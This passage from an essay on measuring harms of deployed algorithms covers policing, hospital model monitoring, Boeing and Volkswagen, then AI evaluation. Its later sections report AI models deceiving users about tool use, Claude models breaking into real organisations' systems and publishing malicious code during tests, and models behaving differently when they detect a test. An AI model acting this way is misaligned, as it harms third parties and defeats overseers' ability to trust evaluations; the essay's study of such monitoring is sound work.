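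The correction treats the algorithm as a black box. A police department needs to know how often officers patrol each area and which crimes they discovered themselves, but not how the software makes its predictions. But if officers search people more aggressively in one area, discoveries no longer reflect the crime rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail.

### Evidence from cities

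There is good evidence that changes in policing change crime records. After New York's police changed their strategy on public marijuana use, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, with the highest proportion in mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods (Isaac 2018, *Human in the Loop*). Policing can also affect what residents report. One study that Isaac cites estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude.

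These cases are evidence that police activity shapes the records, which is half of the loop. They don't show the other half, in which software sends officers back to the same places and its predictions become more confident as a result.

The most direct field test took place in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each test day, officers received a patrol map made either by PredPol's algorithm or by a human analyst, chosen at random. A team including PredPol co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham reported in 2018 that arrests of Black and Latino people did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. This is evidence against a large immediate effect on who gets arrested. However, the software predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Victims often report these crimes, so there was less reason to expect a strong feedback loop than with drug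 crime.

Isaac, who co-wrote the Oakland study, doubts that the result is so reassuring. The researchers counted arrests for every kind of offence, and most were unrelated to the three crimes the software predicted. Inside the areas marked on the maps, arrests were higher on the algorithm's days in eight of nine comparisons by race and division. Isaac also points out that failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that there is none.

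The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up slowly. Because the maps alternated daily within the same divisions, crimes discovered on the algorithm's days could enter the records that analysts used on theirs. Any gradual distortion would then have affected both kinds of map. A separate trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, avoided much of this mixing by comparing whole districts with and without predictive policing. However, its main outcome was property crime, which did not change significantly. The Markup (2021) reports that independent studies of such software are rare because the companies have not released their raw data.

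## Comparison groups and causal corrections

To attribute a harm or benefit to a model, investigators have to compare what happened with what would have happened to the same patients without the model (the counterfactual outcome). Nobody can observe the counterfactual outcome directly, but there are good ways to estimate it, none of which requires knowing how the model works. Estimating it is the best reply to the attribution problem, though how much it achieves depends on what a hospital can afford and what it is willing to assume.

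### Running the model silently

A model's accuracy is easiest to measure before anyone acts on its predictions. In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model live but hides the scores from staff, as Mass General Brigham did with the second Epic model. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto uses such trials. A trial's length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If a model predicts death within six months, the hospital has to wait six months after scoring the last patient.

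Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical project in which 205 of 930 cases over ten months have the outcome. A silent trial of that size could measure a sensitivity of 75% to within about six percentage points. If only 1% of cases had the outcome, the trial would include about nine of them, and the margin of error would be 28 points.

A silent trial can also expose practical faults, such as delays in data entry. A nurse may take a patient's pulse at eight o'clock and enter it at ten. A test on old records might give the model the pulse at eight, but in live use the model wouldn't receive it until ten.

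A silent trial's results are useful only if patients and care stay much the same after launch, and the trial delays any benefit. In the invented hospital where acting on alerts kept 180 of 10,000 patients from deteriorating, a silent trial of that size would leave all 180 to deteriorate. It also can't show whether alerts help, because nobody responds to them. It wouldn't have exposed the asthma problem either, because asthmatics would still have gone to intensive care during the trial.

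### Comparing outcomes before and after launch

The easiest way to measure the effect of showing staff the scores is to compare patients' outcomes before and after. This assumes that nothing else changed. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that pretrial detention fell by 67% after New Jersey adopted algorithmic risk assessments for defendants. But the state was also trying to rely less on cash bail, and they warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms.

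A lack of improvement in outcomes is ambiguous too. Ansari, Baur and Admon point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that an accurate model may not improve outcomes because clinicians don't trust it or have no effective treatment to offer.

A comparison hospital makes the method stronger. Suppose mortality falls from 10% to 9% at a hospital that introduces a model, and from 10% to 9.4% at a similar hospital that doesn't. Subtracting the second fall from the first leaves 0.4 percentage points that might be due to the model. Detecting a given effect this way takes about twice as many patients in each group, because chance now affects four death rates instead of two. The estimate will still be wrong if the first hospital also hired more nurses in the month it introduced the model.

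### Withholding scores from some patients

A hospital can avoid assuming that nothing else changed if it scores every patient but hides the scores of a random few from staff. New nurses or a bad flu season would then affect patients with hidden and visible scores equally. The hospital can also use the hidden scores to measure the model's accuracy, because those scores can't change the patients' care and so alter the outcomes the model predicted.

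Measuring accuracy this way takes few patients. In the invented hospital, the score flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would deteriorate if staff ignored the alerts. If the hospital hides 100 of those alerts, about 30 of the patients will deteriorate, which puts the positive predictive value between 21% and 39%. That range is enough to show that the 12% the hospital observes among treated patients is misleading. However, treatment would have prevented about 18 of those 30 deteriorations.

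Measuring the effect on deaths takes far more patients. Detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9% requires about 13,500 patients in each group, according to the sample-size formula for rare harms. A hospital can withhold scores for a smaller share of patients, but it then has to run the comparison for longer.

| Share of patients without scores | Total patients needed | Extra deaths during the trial if the model lowers mortality to 9% | Extra deaths if the model raises it to 11% |
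|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27,000 to 30,000 | 135 | 150 |
| 10% | 78,000 to 79,000 | 78 | 710 |

Hiding only a tenth of the scores is cautious if the model works. But if the model is harmful, it is much worse than hiding more of them, because about 71,000 patients are exposed to the model before the hospital finds out.

Ansari and colleagues object that once a model is part of normal care, withholding its scores may put patients at risk or deprive them of their share of staff time. This objection is serious if trials have shown that the model saves lives, but it is much weaker for the many devices that have never had such a trial, because nobody knows whether patients are better off with the scores shown or withheld.

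The comparison can still mislead when both groups share the same staff. Nurses may learn from the alerts what to look for and apply it to all patients, which makes the model seem less useful than it is. Visible alerts may also draw nurses away from the patients whose scores are hidden. Those patients then do worse than they would without the model, which makes the model seem more useful than it is.

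Such a trial also measures the effect of offering advice, which is small if people don't follow it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes, but the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. By contrast, in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, using students' data to advise them raised graduation rates by seven percentage points.

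### Randomising whole wards

Researchers can reduce the mixing between groups by randomising wards instead of patients, as in the Saudi trial of sepsis alerts. The main drawback of these cluster-randomised trials is that they need more patients, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits and so tend to have similar outcomes.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar they are. It is roughly the share of all the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards. With m patients in each ward, the trial needs more patients by a factor of

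1 + (m − 1)ρ

If m is 100 and ρ is only 0.01, the factor is 1.99. Detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9% then takes about 26,900 patients in each group instead of 13,500. At 100 patients per ward, that is 269 wards with the model and 269 without it.

Following more patients on each ward reduces the number of wards the trial needs, but only up to a point. With 1,000 patients per ward, it still needs 148 wards in each group, and it would need about 135 however many patients it followed. Few hospital systems have that many wards to randomise.

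The Saudi researchers needed only 45 wards, partly because they switched the alert on in stages. Each ward had patients from before and after the switch, so lasting differences between wards mattered less. The staged rollout also meant they had to adjust for changes over time.

Liu and colleagues note that an organisation without a predictive model would usually use manual rules. A hospital considering an opaque model might therefore learn more by comparing it with a simple score, such as the National Early Warning Score, than with no score.

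### Correcting the observed accuracy

A hospital that can't randomise can try to calculate what its records would have looked like without the model. Ansari and colleagues give a formula for doing this:

PPV without the model = observed PPV − (causal effect of the model ÷ alert rate)

PPV stands for positive predictive value. The causal effect is the rate of bad outcomes with the model minus the rate without it, so it is negative if the model prevents harm.

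In the invented hospital, 1,000 of 10,000 patients have an alert, so the alert rate is 0.1. Of those 1,000 patients, 120 deteriorate, which makes the observed PPV 0.12. The model prevents 180 cases among 10,000 patients, so its causal effect is −0.018. Therefore

PPV without the model = 0.12 − (−0.018 ÷ 0.1) = 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30

This recovers the correct figure of 30%. But the 180 cases the model prevented are hard to count, because the record contains only the patients who deteriorated anyway. Ansari and colleagues assume that the model affects patients only by changing who receives treatment. They multiply the share of patients treated after launch by the average effect of treatment on those patients, then subtract the same product for the period before launch. If staff treated nobody before launch and now treat a tenth of all patients, and treatment lowers the treated patients' risk by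 18 percentage points, the result is 0.1 × −0.18, or −0.018.

The correction depends on knowing how well the treatment works. If the hospital assumes the treatment is half as effective as it really is, it credits the model with preventing 90 cases and gets a PPV of 21%. A similar formula corrects the sensitivity.

| Cases the hospital assumes treatment prevented | Corrected PPV | Corrected sensitivity |
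|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 55% |
| 90 | 21% | 68% |
| 180 | 30% | 75% |

All three rows fit the same record of outcomes, so the hospital has to learn the size of the treatment's effect from another source. A randomised trial would be best. Without one, the hospital has to compare treated and untreated patients in its records, which carries the same risk of hidden differences between the groups as in the TREWS study.

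An error in the treatment effect does less damage if the model prompts few extra treatments for each alert. Ansari and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit that is always full. A model can't increase the number of patients there, so they expect the error to almost cancel out. But it cancels out only if it is the same for patients admitted before and after launch, which seems doubtful because the model's purpose would be to change which patients get the beds.

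They tested the correction on a million simulated patients treated by 100 simulated clinicians. The model's true accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was about 40% too low and the observed PPV about 65% too low. These are relative errors, so a true PPV of 30% would look like roughly 10%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios.

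In a separate simulation using a published early-warning model, the observed AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24 as treatment became more common and more effective. An AUC of 0.24 would normally mean that a model usually ranks lower-risk patients above higher-risk ones.

These results show that ignoring treatment can be disastrous and that the algebra is right. They are weaker evidence of how the correction would perform in a hospital, because the simulated clinicians gave no weight to information that only they could see. Real doctors constantly use such information, and Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule out the errors it causes.

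The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, whereas the Epic Sepsis Model keeps updating its score. It assumes, too, that patients without alerts fare as they would have without the model. If nurses become less watchful with those patients and 50 more of them deteriorate, the model prevents 130 cases overall instead of 180. Even a hospital that knew this net figure exactly would calculate a PPV of 25%, because the formula subtracts the extra cases among unflagged patients from the cases the alerts prevented.

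### Asking doctors for their plans first

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* proves that, without further assumptions, patients' characteristics and outcomes recorded while a system is in use can't show what the outcomes would have been without it. To get round this without hiding scores, it proposes that doctors write down what they intend to do before they see the prediction and make their final decision.

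Suppose doctors plan to treat 300 of 1,000 flagged patients but treat 800 after seeing the alerts. Of the 800 treated, 12% deteriorate, and of the 200 untreated, 30% do, for a total of 96 + 60 = 156 cases. If the doctors had kept to their plans, the same rates would have given 36 + 210 = 246 cases, so the alerts prevented about 90.

This calculation assumes that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have done equally well under the same treatment. It also requires some patients of every kind to go untreated. If doctors had treated all 1,000, the hospital could not have estimated the 30%. The main drawback is the time it takes doctors, although a doctor who knows that an alert is coming may also put less thought into the plan.

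The same idea can work before launch. One doctor sees the model's prediction and records which treatment they would choose, while another treats the patient without seeing the prediction. In a small simulated example, this method correctly predicted that a first model would help and that retraining it on its own results would undo nearly all the benefit.

### Charts for detecting a decline

A hospital may want to know only whether a model has become worse. Dolin and colleagues propose statistical tests for this, with explicit limits on false alarms. One test compares the kinds of patients for whom the model was right or wrong before and after launch. It could detect that a model had improved for younger patients and declined for older ones, even if its average accuracy hadn't changed.

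Dolin and colleagues leave identifying the causes of a failure to later work, and this matters as soon as staff act on the predictions. In the invented hospital, PPV falls from 30% in the silent trial to 12% after launch. With 1,000 alerts in each period, the drop is about ten standard errors. A valid test would almost certainly raise an alarm, even though PPV fell because treatment was working.

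Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, suggest monitoring only the patients who received no extra treatment, since treatment can't have changed their outcomes. They use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. In the simplest version, staff record 1 for each patient who deteriorates and 0 for each who doesn't, subtract the predicted risk, and keep a running total. If the predictions are right, the differences roughly cancel out. If the real risk rises from 10% to 15% while the predictions stay the same, the total grows by about five for every 100 patients. Nobody knows when a change will begin, so the method uses whichever starting point gives the largest total. It raises an alarm when that total passes a limit.

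Untreated patients are usually healthier than treated ones, but Feng and colleagues show that the chart is still valid under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and other recorded characteristics, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how the patients would fare untreated. The second allows doctors to use information missing from the records, as long as the resulting distortion stays constant. Suppose patients with a certain score have a 20% risk, but only 15% of the untreated ones deteriorate because doctors spot and treat the sickest. If the untreated figure later rises to 22%, the hospital can infer that the true risk has risen by seven points, but not that it is now 27% unless it knows the size of the original gap. The chart can therefore detect a decline, but it can't show how accurate the model is, as certification requires.

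The method also works less well when doctors trust the model too much. In one simulation, nearly every patient with a predicted risk above 50% received treatment, and the model then became less accurate mainly for high-risk patients. Few of these patients remained untreated, so the alarm came much later. Detection also got worse when doctors began relying more on their own information just as the model's accuracy declined. Feng and colleagues think such exact timing is unlikely, but doctors who notice bad predictions might well react this way.

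The chart was tested on past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. The chart would have raised an alarm in late 2020 for a change that seemed to have begun that May. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. The chart couldn't show which of these was responsible.

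Watching untreated patients is only one option. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare six charts for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can respond to a prediction by arranging a follow-up appointment. The charts apply three standards, each with either randomised appointments or ordinary records:

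- The model's average predictive values stay above a set level.
- Its predictive values stay above a set level in each of several chosen groups.
- Its predictions are not overconfident for any kind of patient.

The charts for predictive values correct for treatment by weighting untreated patients. If 200 of 1,000 flagged patients go without an appointment, each of them counts five times. If 60 of those 200 return to hospital, the estimate is that 300 of the 1,000 would have returned without appointments. When a hospital randomises appointments, it knows each patient's chance of going without one exactly. Otherwise it has to estimate that chance from a period of use before monitoring starts, and the method fails for any kind of patient who always gets an appointment. This failure becomes more likely as the model gets better and clinicians follow it more closely.

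In simulations, a chart that ignored the effect of appointments was the fastest to raise an alarm when the model declined for all patients, partly because its measured accuracy had already dropped at launch. In other cases it was among the slowest. The overconfidence charts detected declines most reliably, and they did about as well with ordinary records as with randomised appointments. Randomising appointments slowed detection when the decline affected patients without appointments, because it left fewer of those patients to observe.

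This is encouraging for hospitals that can't randomise. But the charts based on ordinary records again depend on the data containing all the important information clinicians have, and the simulations did not include cases where some of it is missing. An overconfidence alarm can also mean that the model was badly calibrated from the start.

### Estimating the effect of a new version

A trial of one model doesn't directly show what its replacement will do, and developers can't run a new trial for every update. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) run the new model on the old trial's patients and calculate the best and worst average outcomes the new model could have produced.

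Their main assumption is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. They also assume that people trust a model more when it is more accurate, which helps when its prediction is right and hurts when its prediction is wrong. An optional third assumption is that giving no alert has the same effect as having no model.

Suppose a trial had 1,000 patients. For 800 of them, the new model gives the same advice as the old one, and 90% survived. Assume for simplicity that these patients would fare the same with either model. The new model adds 150 correct alerts, for patients with an 80% survival rate without an alert, and 50 false alerts, for patients with a 90% survival rate without one.

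| Patients | Survived in the trial | Worst case with the new model | Best case with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with the same advice | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| 150 with a new correct alert | 120 | 120 | 150 |
| 50 with a new false alert | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 885 | 840 | 915 |

The new model's survival rate is between 84% and 91.5%, compared with 88.5% in the trial, so the hospital can't tell whether the update is an improvement. The lower bound is so low because the assumptions allow for every false alert killing a patient. If the hospital knew that a false alert leads only to an unnecessary blood test, it could narrow the range a great deal.

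Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated decisions and outcomes based on a real experiment with bail judges. Its ranges always contained the true value and were 0.12 to 0.45 wide on an outcome scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 to 0.80 for an earlier method. The ranges tended to be widest when the new model gave many more alerts than anyone had received in the trial.

The method suits diagnosis better than early warning because it requires the correct answer for every patient, and the prediction must not change that answer. A doctor can often establish later whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, but a patient who stays well after an alert might or might not have deteriorated without it.

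The main assumption also fails in some of the cases that matter most. In the radiotherapy example, a correct prediction of a poor outlook led the centre to withdraw treatment that would have helped. Zhang and colleagues propose checking whether patients for whom two models in the trial disagreed did better with the model that was wrong. This check can show that the assumption is false but never that it is true, and it can miss harm to individuals because it compares averages.

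### What the hospital still has to know

All of these methods treat the model as a black box, so investigators can sometimes satisfy the fourth premise without understanding the model. They still need causal knowledge of the hospital, such as why doctors treat some patients and not others, how well the treatment works, and what else changed at the time. Randomisation makes much of that knowledge unnecessary, so a good trial is more convincing than a correction. Corrections cost less, but they depend on assumptions that the hospital's records can't confirm.

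The methods also measure average effects, either for all patients or for groups that researchers chose in advance. Suppose that in a trial, using a model in the care of 13,500 patients lowers mortality from 10% to 9%, or about 135 fewer deaths. The model might have prevented about 200 deaths among most patients while doubling the risk of death for one patient in 20, causing nearly 70 deaths. About 200 patients of that kind in each arm of the trial would be enough to detect the doubling, but only if researchers knew to analyze them separately.

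## Whether a clean record carries over, and what this means for advanced AI

A hospital can learn from a good trial what its model did for last year's patients, but it also needs to know what the model will do for next year's. The fifth premise is therefore that the record carries over to new cases. This is true only if the new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the harm.

Suppose a score makes a dangerous mistake with 1 in 1,000 patients under 80 and 1 in 50 patients over 80. At the hospital that kept the record, 5% of patients are over 80, so the overall rate is

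0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195, or about 0.2%

A second hospital, where 40% of patients are over 80, can forecast its own rate by changing the weights:

0.60 × 0.001 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.0086, or about 0.9%

This works because someone thought to compare ages. If the second hospital had compared only the numbers of men and women and found the same mix, it would have expected a rate of 0.2%. Every patient belongs to many groups with different rates, and it is hard to choose which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

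Data can help, since an analyst can check the record to see whether age predicts mistakes. But this works only for features that the hospital recorded and that varied among its patients. If nurses have always used the same brand of blood pressure monitor, the record can't show what will happen when the hospital buys another brand. Someone has to suspect that the brand matters, which requires some idea of how the harm could happen.

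### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 had been flying for half a century when a new version, the MAX, entered service in May 2017. Its larger engines sat further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals.

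On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused the software to push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX repeatedly until the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157.

The MAX had no fatal accidents before October 2018, but its record was short, with about 42,000 flights in the first year. By the rule of three, that many flights without a crash rule out only a crash rate above 1 in 14,000. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had certified the MAX as a variant of the earlier 737s, which had a far longer record. But those aircraft didn't have MCAS, so their record was no evidence of how MCAS would behave.

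Even a much longer record of the MAX might not have helped. Suppose the sensor fails on one flight in 100,000. To show that fewer than one failure in ten ends in a crash, the airlines would need about 30 sensor failures without a crash, which would take about 3 million flights. An engineer who knows that the software depends on a single sensor can put 30 crews in a simulator and make the sensor fail every time. The simulator tests what happens when the sensor fails, though imperfectly, because crews there expect trouble.

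Boeing had some evidence of this kind. Investigators for the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds.

After the first crash, the FAA used its knowledge of the fault to estimate that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, which now looks optimistic. The FAA could identify the danger from how the software worked, but its size also depended on how pilots would behave.

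### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesels are a better case for monitoring. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The council expected the cars to be clean, since all such cars had to pass a laboratory test. The BMW mostly stayed within the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The other two cars were Volkswagens, and one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

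The university published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted in September 2015 that its software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

More of the usual laboratory tests would have produced the same reassuring results. The engineers knew nothing about the software, but they exposed the problem by measuring the cars under real driving conditions.

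The road tests, though, measured exhaust rather than illness. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution had caused about 59 early deaths in the United States. Nobody would have noticed 59 deaths over seven years in national statistics, let alone traced them to a make of car. The tests worked because people already knew which gas to measure and why it was harmful. They also came late, because Volkswagen had been selling these cars in America since 2008.

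Real-world data exposed the diesels quickly because they polluted on every ordinary journey, while the fault in the MAX stayed hidden because it occurred only under a rare condition. General-purpose AI systems have both kinds of fault.

### Replaying real conversations

A popular chatbot holds so many conversations that its developer can count common faults within days. The developer can also use those conversations to forecast how the next version will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a recent conversation with the current model, delete its last reply and have the new model write a new one. A third model then checks that reply for misbehaviour. After the release, they run the same checks on the new model's real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

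The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about which tools the model had used. They updated the method after the model's release, but fixed these forecasts before looking at the actual rates. They also tested the method on earlier releases.

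When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. Those tests use prompts that have caused trouble before, so their results are not representative of ordinary use.

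The simulation did less well against the simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave just like the previous model. It came closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better on average, but it was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So replaying conversations helped mainly when the rate of misbehaviour had changed substantially, and the old record was otherwise a fairly good guide by itself.

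The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service. They calculate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, but they could calculate this only after the release.

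An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by editing files or sending messages. Agents are harder to simulate because what they do next depends on how other software responds. Testing an agent on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the software's responses, using copies of the original code, past responses and read-only access to some services. When a model was given one real and one simulated recording and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulation was made without those aids, the model chose it only 11.6% of the time.

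That result came from OpenAI's own programmers, whose work the company could reconstruct in detail. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a more limited simulation that the bank Nubank uses to test customer-service agents. Nubank replaces any tool that could change something with a mock-up, so the simulation can't show what the agent would do to a customer's account. The bank still bases its release decisions on what happens to real customers.

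A chatbot developer can therefore meet the premises about frequency and timing for common faults, and partly meet the fifth premise. The premise that the harm appears in the record is more doubtful, because OpenAI's method grades replies rather than their effects on users.

The method also can't rule out rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. They add that their results provide no evidence of how well the method would work if models suddenly gained new abilities to act, because old conversations contain no requests that would use them.

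Outsiders can check little of this because independent researchers generally can't get the most informative private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations.

### Small effects on many people

Some possible harms don't appear in any single conversation. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political question might shift the opinions of millions of people over several years without ever giving a reply that a grader would mark as bad.

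The possibility is worth taking seriously. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But people in such experiments usually have one conversation about one subject, so the results are a poor guide to the effects of months of ordinary use.

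Suppose a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and this moved opinion by 1 percentage point over two months. That would be enough to decide a close election, but ordinary monitoring would probably miss it. By the sample-size formula for rare harms, detecting a shift from 50% to 51% on a yes-or-no question takes about 39,000 people in each group. Researchers need fewer if they question the same people before and after. They also need people who did not use the chatbot, who become harder to find as chatbot use spreads. Opinion polls move by more than a point for many other reasons, so researchers couldn't tell from a national trend whether a chatbot was responsible.

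Researchers could avoid the attribution problem by running an experiment in which they chose what the chatbot would do and which opinion to measure. A developer watching for unintended influence would know neither in advance, and might have to check opinions on thousands of subjects.

### Incidents that came to light months later

When an agent breaks into a computer system, the harm is usually much more distinct than a shift in opinion, but several such incidents in 2026 took months to become known.

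On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then checked its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations during these tests. Claude was asked to break into a fictional organisation's computers and was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up meant that it did. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it.

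In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident. By then, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had reported one from its own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone outside the test.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
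| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | Anthropic finds it in August and publishes it in September |
| Three other Claude models enter real organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic finds all three on 24 July, tells the organisations it can reach on 27 July and publishes on 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts against real people in a UK AISI test | July | UK AISI identifies it in July and publishes on 4 August |

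Anthropic's detailed test logs had recorded the harm, but nobody had looked for it. The company began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January incident, which staff found while gathering records for an outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. As with the painkiller rofecoxib, the data needed to detect the problem existed long before anyone knew what to look for.

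Finding the incidents also did not establish what had caused them. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and ignored strong evidence that the systems were real. It reached this view partly by rerunning Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

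These experiments are a good way to address the attribution problem, and they are much easier with software than with patients, since nobody can rerun a patient's hospital stay. But they required detailed records of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, so a record of the damage alone would not have been enough.

The reported rates also depend heavily on the conditions. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. In UK AISI's test, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two figures count somewhat different behaviour, and most of the 141,006 runs probably never gave the model an opportunity to break in. Someone who relied on the lower figure could badly underestimate the risk from an agent with an open internet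 connection and a task it can't complete by permitted means.

### Records of earlier and weaker models

Anthropic studied the January incident less than the others, partly because it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which by August was an older model with substantially different training. That was a reasonable use of researchers' time, but it implies that a finding about one version may not apply to the next.

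Developers nevertheless use the records of old models to judge new ones. Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four reasons to think that its current models have no severe hidden faults in what they aim to do. One is experience with earlier models, and another is a direct assessment of the current ones. The report also lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

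Experience with earlier models is relevant to later ones when a developer builds them in similar ways. If ten models have shown no sign of a tendency to deceive, that should lower our estimate of the chance that the eleventh has one. How much it should lower the estimate depends on whether the first ten caused no harm because they were trustworthy or because they were incapable of serious damage.

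Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this question for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

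If they are right, the clean record is least useful where people most want to rely on it. In an invented example, an agent tries something destructive once in 10,000 tasks. The current version succeeds in 1% of its attempts, so a million tasks contain about 100 attempts and one success. The next version makes attempts at the same rate but succeeds in half of them, so a million tasks contain about 50 successes. Someone who had recorded only successful harm would have no reason to expect the increase. Counting failed attempts too would give a much better forecast, if the attempts are visible and the new version makes them at the same rate.

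Capabilities are changing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. The review also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Frequent new versions make these problems worse because, as with medical software, no single version has a long record. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did better, but Anthropic had not predicted how badly Mythos 5 would behave. It had trained two variants of Mythos 5 and chosen the one that was more pleasant to use. The other had received extra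 training in respecting limits, and Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave this training out.

### When a model recognises a test

Developers could test each new version thoroughly instead of relying on old records. But such testing has the same weakness as the emissions tests if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

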